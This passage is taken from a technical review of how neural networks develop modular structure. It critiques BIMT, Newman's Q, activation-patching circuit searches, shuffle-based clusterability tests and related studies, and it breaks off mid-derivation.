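They then measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from one module's activity, removed a module to see which digit the network then handled worse, and checked which digit the module's activity varied with. All three gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

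The formula helps to explain this. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 connections in each direction, far more than the tidy solution needs. A single connection in each direction gives a Q of 0.498. The two scores are similar even though the first network has about 69 times as many connections between its modules, so a high Q is poor evidence by itself that two modules do different things.

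Béna and Goodman found much less specialisation when both modules received both digits, and it appeared mainly when a module was too small to recognise both. In the BIMT experiment in *Growing Brains*, every hidden neuron can receive every input, so any specialisation has to come from the tasks and the penalties. Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changes over time, dropping as soon as modules with many connections between them began to communicate. Task variance averages over time, so it could hide such changes.

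They also point out that both BIMT and the spatially embedded networks needed an extra technique on top of connection cost. For BIMT, that is presumably the swap. The experiment in *Growing Brains* has no condition with the length penalty alone, so we can't tell how much of the clustering would remain without the swap.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case against inferring function from structure. For example, Soligo and colleagues found that, at one setting, isolated modules matched poorly with correlated neurons. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters lowers accuracy and still doesn't give the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs instead produced groups whose activity tracked particular classes, with nearly the original accuracy.

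A separable task is not enough to make neurons specialise either. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), a recurrent network had to remember two independent signals. Its neurons responded to mixtures of both unless training also penalised the information that two groups of neurons shared. With that penalty, specialised function developed before specialised wiring. *Growing Brains* claims "co-emergence" in its title but measured only finished networks, so the order in which function and location developed there is unknown.

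### When distance affects the computation

In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, which take longer to reach more distant neurons. Moving a neuron therefore changes what the network computes, so the permutation symmetry that makes placement arbitrary in an L1 network no longer holds. Gradient descent can also train the positions directly, without swaps. They did not repeat the shuffling test.

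Mészáros and colleagues trained networks with 128 hidden neurons to recognise spoken digits from 700 input channels, each for a band of sound frequencies. They compared a plain L1 penalty with one scaled by distance. In one example with a weak plain L1 penalty, channels for different frequency bands connected to separate regions. A functional map can therefore form without a penalty on connection length, provided that distance matters in some other way.

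They also predicted each hidden neuron's position from its input weights and report high accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the maps. With 700 weights per neuron and only 128 neurons, a regression can fit almost any set of positions, even random ones, so its accuracy is informative only when measured on neurons left out of the fit.

Distance-scaled penalties did affect structural modularity. As the penalty grew stronger, modularity kept rising in the networks with distance scaling, while in the others it peaked at a weaker penalty. But at the strongest setting, the networks without distance scaling no longer relied on their recurrent connections, and pruning all of those connections did not reduce accuracy. The widest gap in modularity is therefore between networks that use their recurrent connections and networks that don't.

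## Do the modules make a network easier to analyse?

Liu and colleagues hope that visible modules will complement other tools of mechanistic interpretability, such as interventions on individual neurons. In January 2024, Nainani ran an automated search for circuits on networks with and without BIMT. Nainani concludes that BIMT significantly improves circuit discovery, but the figures show little more than that BIMT's circuits have fewer connections. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for modules in networks that steer agents through grid worlds. Their case for modules is stronger, though the inputs in their task make modules easy to form.

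### How activation patching finds a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one piece of its behaviour. Activation patching looks for circuits by copying activity from one run of the network into another. Nainani wanted the part of a digit classifier that detects closed circles, and used pairs of digits that differ in this respect, such as 8 and 3. The search works as follows:

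1. Give the network an 8 (the clean input) and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Give it a 3 (the corrupted input), which changes the output.
3. Run the 3 again, but replace one neuron's activation with its value from the run on the 8. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the ten output scores, called logits, are from the scores for the 8.
5. Do this for every neuron, and keep the K neurons in each layer that bring the output closest to the clean one on average.

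The distance in step 4 is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of ten scores. Nainani calls this the logit difference, a term that more often means the score for one answer minus the score for another.

Using a real 3 as the corrupted input is a sensible alternative to adding random noise, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting an input make a model behave abnormally, which would make the results unreliable. It also finds that the choice of metric and corruption method can change which parts of a model look important.

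The result also depends on the direction of copying. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the original activity was necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose the score for 8 is high if either of two neurons is active, and both are active for an 8 and silent for a 3. Copying either one into the run on the 3 restores the score, so Nainani's search ranks both highly, but silencing only one in the run on the 8 changes nothing. If the score is high only when both neurons are active, copying one into the run on the 3 has no effect, so the search can miss both, although silencing either would lower the score for the 8.

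Nainani chose the first direction because the second tends to miss neurons in networks with redundant parts. This is a good reason for an ordinary network but a weaker one for a BIMT network, because the penalty discourages duplicates, which makes neurons that only work together the greater concern.

### Five networks and two circuits

Nainani trained one digit classifier under each of five regimes (no penalty, L1, L1 + Local, L1 + Swap and BIMT), following the settings in Liu and colleagues' code. Nainani then searched each network for two circuits, one for circles and one for straight lines. The input pairs for circles were 8 with 3 and 6 with 5. For straight lines, the clean input was a digit such as 4 and the corrupted input was a digit such as 9.

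In the table, the logit difference measures how far the circuit's output is from the whole network's, so lower is better. "Connections kept" is one minus the circuit sparsity that Nainani reports.

| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Connections kept, circles / lines | Search time in seconds, circles / lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% / 1.6% | 93.8 / 84.5 |
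| L1 + Local | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% / 1.9% | 94.3 / 86.5 |
| L1 + Swap | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% / 4.2% | 94.8 / 86.9 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% / 4.4% | 94.3 / 86.1 |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% / 13.7% | 95.4 / 86.5 |

BIMT comes first in every column, but the four networks with a penalty differ much less from each other than from the network without one. For lines, BIMT and plain L1 are practically tied.

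### A distance without a scale

A logit difference of 1.27 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the logits are. Liu and colleagues trained their digit network with squared error, and the usual targets for that loss are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. A well-trained network's ten outputs then form a vector of length about 1. If Nainani kept this loss and these targets, a circuit that output ten zeros for every image would have a logit difference of about 1, which is better than that of every circuit in the table.

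Nainani's formula suggests that the table may instead report the distance between the patched run on the 3 and the clean run on the 8. Without patching, this distance would be about 1.41, the distance between perfect answers of "3" and "8". BIMT's 1.27 would then be an improvement of about 10%, and for circles the other four networks would do worse than no patching.

The BIMT circuit still classifies 3s and 8s with 97.04% accuracy. A circuit can rank the scores correctly but get their sizes wrong. For example, one that doubled every output of the original network would make all the same decisions and still have a logit difference of about 1. Accuracy is easier to interpret than logit difference, and by that measure the L1 circuit is nearly as good, at 96.08%. Nainani describes the two circuits as comparable.

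With a different loss, such as cross-entropy, the logits would have no natural size, and a penalty on the weights would tend to shrink the logits. Penalised networks would then have smaller logit differences partly for that reason. Dividing the differences by the distance between the unpatched outputs would remove this dependence on logit size. The ratio is 0 when patching completely restores the clean output and 1 when it has no effect.

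The measure also includes changes in all ten scores, even those for digits irrelevant to the question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using a range of metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, and warns against metrics that pick up unintended information. The score for 8 minus the score for 3 would have been a natural second measure.

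### One network per regime

The ± values in the table understate the uncertainty. Nainani repeated the measurements on 50 samples of 500 images, so the intervals measure how much the results vary with the images, but not how much they would vary between networks trained the same way. Liu and colleagues saw connectivity graphs change considerably with the random seed, so the variation between networks could be large.

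The table gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance between training runs. If L1 + Swap only reorders the neurons of an L1 network, as seems likely, the two networks should score the same apart from this variation, because patching doesn't depend on the order. The L1 + Swap network scores 0.39 lower than the L1 network for circles and 0.31 higher for lines.

BIMT's advantage over L1 is 1.07 for circles, nearly three times the larger of these gaps, but only 0.05 for lines. Its advantage over L1 + Local is 0.52 for circles and 0.14 for lines. So the result for circles may well be real, but the result for lines is no evidence for BIMT. Averaging the two tasks gives stronger support for BIMT, because L1 and L1 + Swap nearly agree (1.86 and 1.82) and BIMT is clearly lower (1.30). However, two networks give only a crude gauge, and their agreement could be luck. Training five networks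 per regime, as Liu and colleagues did for their accuracy figures, would have given a proper answer.

The difference in connections is more convincing. BIMT's circuits keep about a third as many connections as L1's, a far larger gap than between L1 and L1 + Swap. But this probably reflects the networks more than the search. In the network without a penalty, both circuits keep exactly 13.65% of the connections, presumably because the search always selects the same number of neurons and no connections between them are missing. The other networks already have fewer connections, so almost any selection of neurons would yield a sparser circuit. Nainani acknowledges that sparse networks produce sparse circuits. L1 + Local is nearly as sparse as BIMT, so the swaps added little here.

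Modularity also probably had little to do with it. Liu and colleagues report in their journal article that Newman's Q for the digit classifier, averaged over five seeds, is 0.07 without a penalty, 0.10 with L1 and 0.24 with BIMT. Even the BIMT score is below 0.3, Newman's rule of thumb for a good division. The digit classifier is therefore a poor test of how modules affect an analysis.

### Are these circuits for circles and lines?

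Any neuron that helps to tell an 8 from a 3 can rank highly in the search, even if it doesn't respond to circles. The two digits differ mainly on the left, where the 3 is open. A neuron that responds to any ink in that area would rank highly, but it would respond just as strongly to the straight left side of a badly drawn 5.

Nainani expects a circle detector to respond to 0, 6, 8 and 9, but only 6 and 8 of these appear in the pairs used in the search. If the circuit also responded to 0 and 9, that would be fair evidence that it detects circles, because those digits played no part in selecting it. Nainani does not report this simple check.

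The search for lines has a worse problem. A 4 and a 9 both have a straight stroke on the right, and the main difference is that the loop of the 9 is closed. The same is true of 7 and 9, another suggested pair. A circle detector would rank highly in this search too, because patching in its low value from a 4 makes a 9 look less like a 9. The two searches may have found mostly the same neurons, which would be easy to check by counting how many they share.

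Both circuits also need testing on digits they are not supposed to handle. An accuracy of 97% on 3s and 8s would be little evidence of specialisation if the same circuit did equally well on 1s and 7s, since it would then be the digit classifier with some parts missing. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in networks that learn several rules at once, including arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits. It extracts groups of units or of individual weights, and each group kept higher relative accuracy on its own rules than on the others. Nainani's design does not include this comparison.

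Nainani also raises a doubt about the method as a whole. Pressure to use few neurons might make each remaining neuron respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. The circuit diagram would then be sparse, but each part would be harder to understand, and measuring sparsity or logit difference would not reveal the problem.

### Time and memory

Nainani expected modular training to speed up the search by narrowing it, and decided in advance that relatively similar search times would show the hypothesis was false. For circles, the search was 1.7% faster in the BIMT network than in the network without a penalty, and 0.6% faster than in the L1 network. For lines, the gains were 2.3% and 1.8%. Nainani counts these results as support, but differences this small should refute the hypothesis under the stated criterion.

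These gains are about as large as differences that have nothing to do with modularity. Classifying 500,000 images took 65.77 seconds with the BIMT network and 64.65 with the L1 network, a difference of 1.7%. Both networks have the same architecture and perform the same multiplications, so the difference must come from the software, the hardware or chance.

A large gain was unlikely because the search patches every neuron in turn and runs the network each time, no matter how little the neuron does. A search that skipped neurons with only tiny weights would benefit from sparsity, but it would also benefit from L1. It could benefit from modularity only if it tested whole groups of neurons before testing the individual neurons in them.

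BIMT increases the memory and time needed for training. The two regimes with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory as the others and took much longer. The swaps were the main source of this overhead, not the stored coordinates and distance calculations, as Nainani had expected. In Soligo and colleagues' smaller networks, however, the penalty added more time than the swaps.

### Modules in a navigating agent

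Soligo and colleagues look for groups of strongly connected neurons and then work out what each group does, instead of starting from a particular behaviour. They study policy networks, which turn an agent's observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards, and its return is the total reward it collects.

*Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) first described two parallel modules, one for each axis of a two-dimensional grid world. The July 2025 version, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers two- and three-dimensional grids. The worlds come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple environments for testing reinforcement learning agents.

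Their training method adapts BIMT, mainly by making the penalty grow with the logarithm of a weight's size instead of in proportion to it, so the push toward zero weakens as a weight grows. With a penalty of log(1 + |w|), for example, the push on a weight of 4 is a fifth of the push on a weight near zero. Such a penalty also favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. Two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Under plain L1, the total is 2 in both cases.

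The rest of the procedure is BIMT's neuron swaps, followed by pruning and fine-tuning. Pruning makes the network easier to analyse because it sets the unneeded connections to exactly zero, which BIMT alone does not do.

### Finding the modules automatically

Starting at any neuron and following its connections until there are no more would find a circuit only if pruning had left it completely separate from the other. A single shared input joins the two into one piece. Soligo and colleagues therefore use the Louvain method, which searches for a division with a high Newman's Q.

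The method begins with every neuron in a group of its own. It takes each neuron in turn and moves it to the neighbouring group that raises Q the most. When neuron i, alone in its group, joins group C, the score changes by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{k_i\,K_C}{2m^2}$$

Here k_{i,C} is the weight of the connections between the neuron and the group, k_i is the total weight at the neuron, K_C is the total weight at all the group's neurons, and m is the total weight in the network. When no move raises Q, the method treats each group as a single neuron and repeats the process until merging groups no longer raises Q.

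Soligo and colleagues say that standard network analysis has limitations when applied to neural networks. One limitation appears in a small example with two separate circuits, each a chain of an input neuron, two hidden neurons and an output neuron. The three connections in each chain have weights 1, 0.5 and 1, so the total connection weight, m, is 5.

Grouping the input with the first hidden neuron raises Q by 1/5 − (1 × 1.5)/50 = 0.17. Grouping the second hidden neuron with the output also raises Q by 0.17, while adding it to the first pair would raise Q by only 0.025. Each chain therefore splits into two pairs. Merging these pairs would change Q by 0.5/5 − (2.5 × 2.5)/50 = −0.025, so the method stops. It returns four modules with a Q of 0.55, while the correct division into two circuits has a Q of 0.50.

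If the neurons use the activation function ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's function. Rescaling can therefore make all three weights in each chain 0.79, and the Louvain method then finds the two circuits correctly. The method can find either two or four modules in the same computation, depending on how the weights are scaled.

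Neuron activity can help choose between the two answers. In the example, all the neurons in a chain depend on the same input, so they tend to vary together, and clustering by activity would suggest two groups. Soligo and colleagues use this idea to extend the Louvain method with a score they call correlation alignment. They measure agreement between the structural modules and the groups of correlated neurons with the adjusted Rand index. The index counts the pairs of neurons that both groupings put together and corrects for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the activity clusters match the chains, the four half-chains in the example would score about 0.36 and the two whole chains would score 1.

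A second score, isolation, measures how well the connections stay within the modules. The two scores can differ, as when removing the penalty on vertical connections produced modules that were well isolated but poorly aligned.

Correlated inputs can also make alignment misleading. In the small network where A and C form one circuit and B and D the other, but A responds like B and C like D, the structural division is correct. But it has no pair in common with the grouping by response, so the index is −0.5. Since the extended method uses alignment to find modules, high alignment in its results isn't independent evidence that the modules are functional, and that evidence has to come from the interventions.

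### Separate axes and a shared key

Soligo and colleagues report that distinct modules for movement along each axis emerged consistently, two in the two-dimensional grid and three in the three-dimensional one. In the two-dimensional grid, both modules keep using the identity of the key, an input that doesn't belong to either axis. That is reasonable if the key determines where the agent should go, because the target then matters in every direction, but it means the modules aren't fully independent. The Louvain method puts each neuron, including this input, in exactly one group, so a list of the modules' members wouldn't show that both modules use it.

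To check what the modules do, the researchers changed their weights directly before running the agent. They report that the interventions verified the modules' functions. In the three-dimensional grid, an intervention they call saturation reduced the return by 36% according to their text, though the returns in their table imply about 40%. (A saturated neuron is, in general, one stuck at an extreme value, so that it no longer follows its input.)

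A lower return alone wouldn't identify a module's function, because damage to any important group of weights can make an agent collect less reward. A selective failure, in which the agent goes wrong along one axis but still moves correctly along the others, would be better evidence. Modules can also save an analyst work, because a network with 64 hidden neurons and three modules gives three guesses to test instead of 64. Nainani's search went neuron by neuron, so it didn't benefit from this.

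The task favoured modules, however, because the agent receives the relative positions of objects as a separate number for each axis. To move correctly along one axis, it mostly needs the number for that axis, so the inputs are already divided in the same way as the modules. Soligo and colleagues could make the task harder without removing any information by replacing the offsets x and y with x + y and x − y. The network would then have to combine the two inputs to form a module for either original axis. Giving the agent only an image of the grid would make the task harder still.

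### Modules that are not groups of neurons

Both studies assume that the parts of a network are sets of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) question this assumption in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They distinguish three levels of modularity. At the unit level, different computations use different neurons. At the orthogonal level, the computations share neurons but can be separated by rotating the network's activity. At the linear level, separating them takes a more general linear transformation.

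Suppose a network stores two unrelated quantities, u and v, in two neurons whose activations are (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Each neuron carries both quantities, so switching off either neuron damages both computations. But the sum of the two activations depends only on u, and their difference only on v. Removing activity along the sum direction deletes u and leaves v intact. Neuron-by-neuron patching and the Louvain method would both miss this separation.

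Saha and colleagues learned such decompositions for vision models, language models and recurrent networks trained on several tasks, and tested them by selectively removing parts. Networks without modules at the level of units often had clear ones at the level of these directions. So an ordinary network with a tangled-looking connectivity graph or a low Q may still be easy to decompose with the right method.

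BIMT may sometimes make existing modules visible without making the network any more modular, because its L1 penalty depends on which directions the neurons represent. If u and v have a neuron each, a later neuron that uses only u can get it through a single weight of 1. If the two neurons mix u and v as above, the later neuron needs two weights of 1/√2, and the penalty is about 1.41 times as large. When later neurons use u and v separately, the penalty therefore favours networks whose computations line up with their neurons, as probably happened with the rings in the modular addition network. An analyst would then not have to learn a rotation, but plain L1 could have the same benefit. A useful test would compare BIMT networks with ordinary networks after a decomposition like that of Saha and colleagues, with the same removal tests on both.

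## Does pricing length add anything beyond plain sparsity and pruning?

BIMT includes an L1 penalty, which makes a network sparser on its own. Crediting the length weighting with the modules therefore requires evidence that it adds something plain L1 or pruning would not have produced. The published scores are higher with BIMT on every task, but sparsity alone also raises the usual score.

### How far plain L1 gets

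In their journal article, Liu and colleagues report Newman's Q for all eight tasks, averaged over five random seeds. The last column of the table, calculated from these averages, gives plain L1's gain in Q over no penalty as a share of BIMT's gain.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Share reached by L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (a), independence | 0.207 ± 0.025 | 0.512 ± 0.042 | 0.581 ± 0.042 | 82% |
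| Formula (b), feature sharing | 0.151 ± 0.015 | 0.456 ± 0.035 | 0.543 ± 0.063 | 78% |
| Formula (c), compositionality | 0.145 ± 0.023 | 0.328 ± 0.027 | 0.392 ± 0.021 | 74% |
| Two moons | 0.291 ± 0.032 | 0.289 ± 0.016 | 0.338 ± 0.039 | none |
| Modular addition | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.027 | 71% |
| Permutations | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.371 ± 0.031 | 0.634 ± 0.043 | 48% |
| In-context regression | 0.085 ± 0.014 | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.161 ± 0.013 | none |
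| Handwritten digits | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.238 ± 0.021 | 16% |

The gap between L1 and BIMT is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ± values are standard deviations, the gap is at least 2.5 times its standard error on every task, and more than ten times on permutations, in-context regression and digits.

The last column may understate how much of BIMT's modularity comes from sparsity, because the L1 networks may have been trained under a weaker penalty. If Liu and colleagues made their baseline by setting A to zero and kept λ and y*, its connections are penalized only at the basic rate λy*. BIMT adds a penalty for sideways distance, which averages 2/3 for two random positions on a line of width 2. In an untrained formula network, where y* is 0.1, the average connection is then penalized almost eight times as heavily under BIMT as under L1. For modular addition and permutations,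 where y* is 0.5, the ratio is 2.3. The difference shrinks as training removes the long connections, but a stronger L1 penalty might have closed part of the gap in modularity.

BIMT and L1 aren't compared at equal loss either. On formulas (b) and (c), BIMT's Q is less than 0.1 higher than L1's, while its loss is about seven times as large. An L1 network allowed the same loss could also have been sparser. The permutation task is better evidence for BIMT, since its Q is 0.26 higher and both methods reach 100% accuracy, but the two networks may still have kept different numbers of connections.

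### Why sparse networks get high scores

Matching the loss and the sparsity would be less urgent if Q responded only to modules. It also responds to sparsity, as a small example shows. Take two layers of six neurons and connect every neuron in one to every neuron in the other with equal weight. No division of this network scores above zero. Now remove two thirds of the connections, so that each neuron keeps two and the remaining 12 connections form a single closed ring. Cutting the ring into three arcs of four neurons gives

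$$Q = 3\left[\frac{3}{12} - \left(\frac{8}{24}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.42$$

The ring's modularity score, Q, is well above Newman's rule of thumb of 0.3, but the ring has no real groups, because moving all three cuts along by one neuron gives an equally good division. A length penalty pushes networks toward this kind of wiring, in which neighbours connect to neighbours, so it can raise Q without creating any boundary between modules.

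*Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) points out that trees and treelike networks have high modularity. Suppose a network combines eight inputs in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one output remains. It has 15 neurons and 14 connections, all serving the same output. With equal weights, dividing it into four groups can give a Q of 0.51. This matters for BIMT because its network for modular addition looks like a tree.

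Layers can also raise the score. Suppose a network has three fully connected layers of weights, each with the same total weight spread evenly. Grouping the inputs with the first hidden layer, and the second hidden layer with the outputs, gives a Q of 0.17, even though these "modules" are just the front and back halves of the network. Liu and colleagues' networks without a penalty score between 0.07 and 0.29, and layering may account for much of that.

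Even a random network can get a respectable Q score, because Q's null model doesn't account for the analyst's search for the best division. Twelve neurons can be divided in more than four million ways, and some of those divisions will fit accidental clumps in the wiring. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed both numerically and analytically that random graphs have modularity for this reason. They were responding to suggestions that modularity in complex networks may arise from evolutionary selection, and argued that significance tests have to account for these fluctuations. Theorists still study the effect, for example in *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs* (2023).

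Two rows of the table above show the problem in BIMT's own results. BIMT scores 0.34 on two moons, although all the useful neurons contribute to a single score and the circuit has no obvious modules. Formula (a) has two natural modules, but a division into two groups can never score above 0.5. L1 (0.51) and BIMT (0.58) both average more than that, so in typical runs the search must have divided the networks into three or more groups. The difference between their scores therefore doesn't measure how cleanly the networks split into the two natural modules.

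### Comparing a network with its own shuffles

A better test compares each network with scrambled copies of itself. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made 50 copies of a trained network, randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. The copies have the same layers, sparsity and set of weights as the original. If the original divides into groups more cleanly than all 50 copies, sparsity alone can't explain why.

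Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q. They split the neurons into 12 groups. For each group, they divide the weight of the connections that leave it by the total weight at its neurons, and the n-cut is the sum of these fractions. The n-cut divided by 12 is the probability that a connection leaves its group, if the group is chosen at random and the connection is then chosen from those at the group's neurons in proportion to weight. A lower probability means a more clusterable network.

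The table gives this chance for fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, after pruning 90% of the weights. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training.

| Task and training | Trained | Shuffled | Beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no penalty | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, L2 | 69% | 72% | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, L1 | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
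| Random images, nothing learned | 78% | 78% | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, memorised | 73% | 76% | 10 of 10 |
| Polynomials, no penalty | 67% | 78% | 5 of 5 |
| Polynomials, L1 | 56% | 71% | 5 of 5 |

Pruned digit networks are reliably but only slightly more clusterable than their shuffles. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It used four groups and 320 shuffles per network. Seven of ten digit networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, as were all ten networks trained on images of clothing, but only one of ten trained on small photographs was. Five of the photograph networks were less clusterable than all their shuffles.

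Filan and colleagues measured the effect of sparsity directly by training networks on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels. Accuracy stayed at 10%, the rate for guessing. Pruning still lowered the chance of leaving a group from 86% to 78%, and the shuffled copies reached the same 78%. A digit network starts at about 86% before training and ends at 74%, so about two thirds of that apparent gain in modularity appears even in a network that has learned nothing.

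With only 3,000 noise images and longer training, networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more modular than copies with shuffled weights. Training had therefore arranged the weights non-randomly. But random labels have no natural subtasks, so a network that passes the shuffle test may still not have meaningful modules.

### What the shuffles imply about L1

The strangest result in the table is that L1 networks trained on digits are far less clusterable than their shuffles. The same holds for Filan and colleagues' other image classifiers trained with L1. They trained 25 networks with L1, across two image collections for fully connected networks and three setups for convolutional ones, and none was more clusterable than all its shuffles, before or after pruning.

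A likely reason is that L1 concentrates the surviving weight on a few neurons. Suppose 50 strong connections remain between two layers of 100 neurons, all between the same ten neurons on each side, so that they form one dense block. A shuffle scatters them over 10,000 possible places, and about 37% of them will then share no neuron with any other connection. The shuffled copy falls into fragments, which are very easy to divide into groups. A working network can't fragment like this, because signals have to get from the inputs to the outputs.

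Filan and colleagues had a related problem with L2 regularization. Some of their networks had an n-cut close to zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest, so they retrained those networks until this no longer happened. That was reasonable, but the problem shows how easily disconnected fragments can produce an excellent score.

On formula (a), plain L1 raises Q from 0.21 to 0.51, and BIMT reaches 0.58. Liu and colleagues published no scores for shuffled networks, and a shuffled copy of the L1 network might score even higher than the original. If so, the rise would not be evidence of modules, and one couldn't say that L1 supplies 82% of BIMT's modularity. The same doubt applies to BIMT's score.

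Plain L1 sometimes passes the shuffle test. On the polynomial task, the network receives two numbers, x and y, and has to output 512 polynomials built from the same nine terms. The L1 networks beat all their shuffles after pruning, perhaps because computing each term once and reusing it is an efficient solution. But they fitted much worse than networks trained without a penalty, with a test loss of 0.19 against 0.02. A network also benefits from sharing squares between outputs in BIMT's formula (b), so plain L1 might pass a shuffle test there too.

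Filan and colleagues also produced clusters with little extra computation, using neither distances nor an ongoing penalty. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten labels at random. They multiplied weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same label by 4.6, which keeps the average size unchanged, then trained and pruned as usual. On digits, the chance of leaving a group fell to 48%, compared with 77% for the shuffles, and test accuracy stayed at 98%. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks. Since the labels had nothing to do with the digits, the result is another reason not to infer function from structure. The method is also a baseline that a length penalty ought to beat.

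### Which part of BIMT makes the network sparser?

Liu and colleagues did compare the parts of BIMT on one small problem. The network receives four numbers and has to compute

$$y_1 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$$

The natural solution computes the two products in parallel and then takes their sum and difference. The two parts meet at the outputs because each output depends on both products. The inputs start in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, which puts x₁ and x₄ at opposite ends of the layer.

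Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers under each of the five regimes, from no penalty to full BIMT. They ranked all the weights and biases in each network by size, set everything below a threshold to zero, and recorded the test loss and the number of parameters left. Repeating this for many thresholds gave a curve of test loss against remaining parameters for each regime. BIMT and L1 + Local had better curves than the other regimes, including L1 alone.

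The pruning test is the best evidence in the original work that length weighting adds something to L1. It doesn't use Q, so it avoids the problems with that score. The BIMT network had a lower loss than the L1 network, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result. The test also suggests that the swaps contribute little to sparsity, because L1 + Local prunes as well as full BIMT. L1 + Local does sometimes leave long connections, which make the drawing harder to read. Nainani's digit circuits gave a similar result, but in the recurrent networks on a line, L1 and BIMT traded error against sparsity about equally well.

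Length weighting could make a network sparser without making it more modular, just by breaking ties. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, and a later neuron has to receive it with a total weight of 1. Plain L1 gives the same penalty whether one connection has a weight of 1 or both have a weight of 0.5. If the connections have lengths 0.1 and 0.6, the weighted penalty is 0.1 for using only the shorter one and 0.35 for using both equally, so it leaves one connection instead of two. Such ties probably matter most early in training, before L1 has removed the duplicates.

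Random penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.6 would break ties just as well as weights based on length, even if no arrangement of the neurons matched them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the benefit comes from penalizing shorter connections less or only from penalizing connections unequally. It also used a single problem and seemingly one network per regime. The curves come from varying the pruning threshold, not the penalty strength λ, so a different L1 strength might have given a better L1 curve.

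### Holding the average price fixed

Mészáros and colleagues removed one of these uncertainties in their recurrent spiking networks. They divided all distances by their mean before scaling the L1 penalty by distance, so the average penalty coefficient was the same as under plain L1 and only the balance between near and far connections differed. They trained 20 networks for each setting and varied the penalty's strength.

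Only the networks with distance-scaled penalties kept becoming more modular as the penalty increased. Except at the strongest setting, where the other networks no longer relied on their recurrent connections, this supports the idea that scaling the penalty by distance affects wiring in a way that an equally strong L1 penalty does not.

However, the modularity scores have no correction for what a shuffled network would get. Mészáros and colleagues did apply such a correction to another measure, the clustering coefficient, which captures how strongly a neuron's partners connect to each other. They divided it by the value for randomly shuffled weights. On this corrected measure, plain L1 came out *ahead* of the distance-scaled penalty. A high clustering coefficient doesn't require separate modules, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the advantage of distance pricing clearly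 depends on the choice of measure, and nobody knows whether it would survive a shuffle correction to Q. (One can't apply the clustering coefficient to BIMT's layered networks, because they contain no triangles of connected neurons.)

Mészáros and colleagues also trained networks without any penalty and then removed the longest 5% to 30% of connections. Modularity rose clearly when the neurons had positions. When each connection instead had its own freely trained delay, modularity changed about as much as it did for a random matrix.

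A higher modularity score (Q) after the longest connections are cut looks like evidence that training created local modules, but geometry alone could produce it. If neurons are scattered over a plane and each connects to every other, cutting the longest connections always leaves nearby neurons connected and distant ones apart, which raises Q even in an untrained network. Freely trained delays don't have to match distances between neurons in any layout, so cutting the longest of them can resemble cutting at random. A fairer baseline would be a random network whose neurons also have positions.

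### Modular wiring without positions

In December 2025, Qian, Liang and Fiete showed in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that a network can develop modular wiring even when its neurons have no positions. Their main task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different nonlinear function of one input. The network has three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons. During training, they added noise to each neuron's activity h, with variance proportional to |h|^α.

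With α = 0, the noise does not depend on a neuron's activity, and the trained network mixed the four inputs. With α = 1 or 2, more active neurons are noisier, and the network separated into four channels. Setting α = 1 imitates the Poisson-like variability of biological neurons, whose variance grows in proportion to their average firing rate.

To see why this matters, consider one hidden layer. The noise increases the squared error of the outputs by an average of

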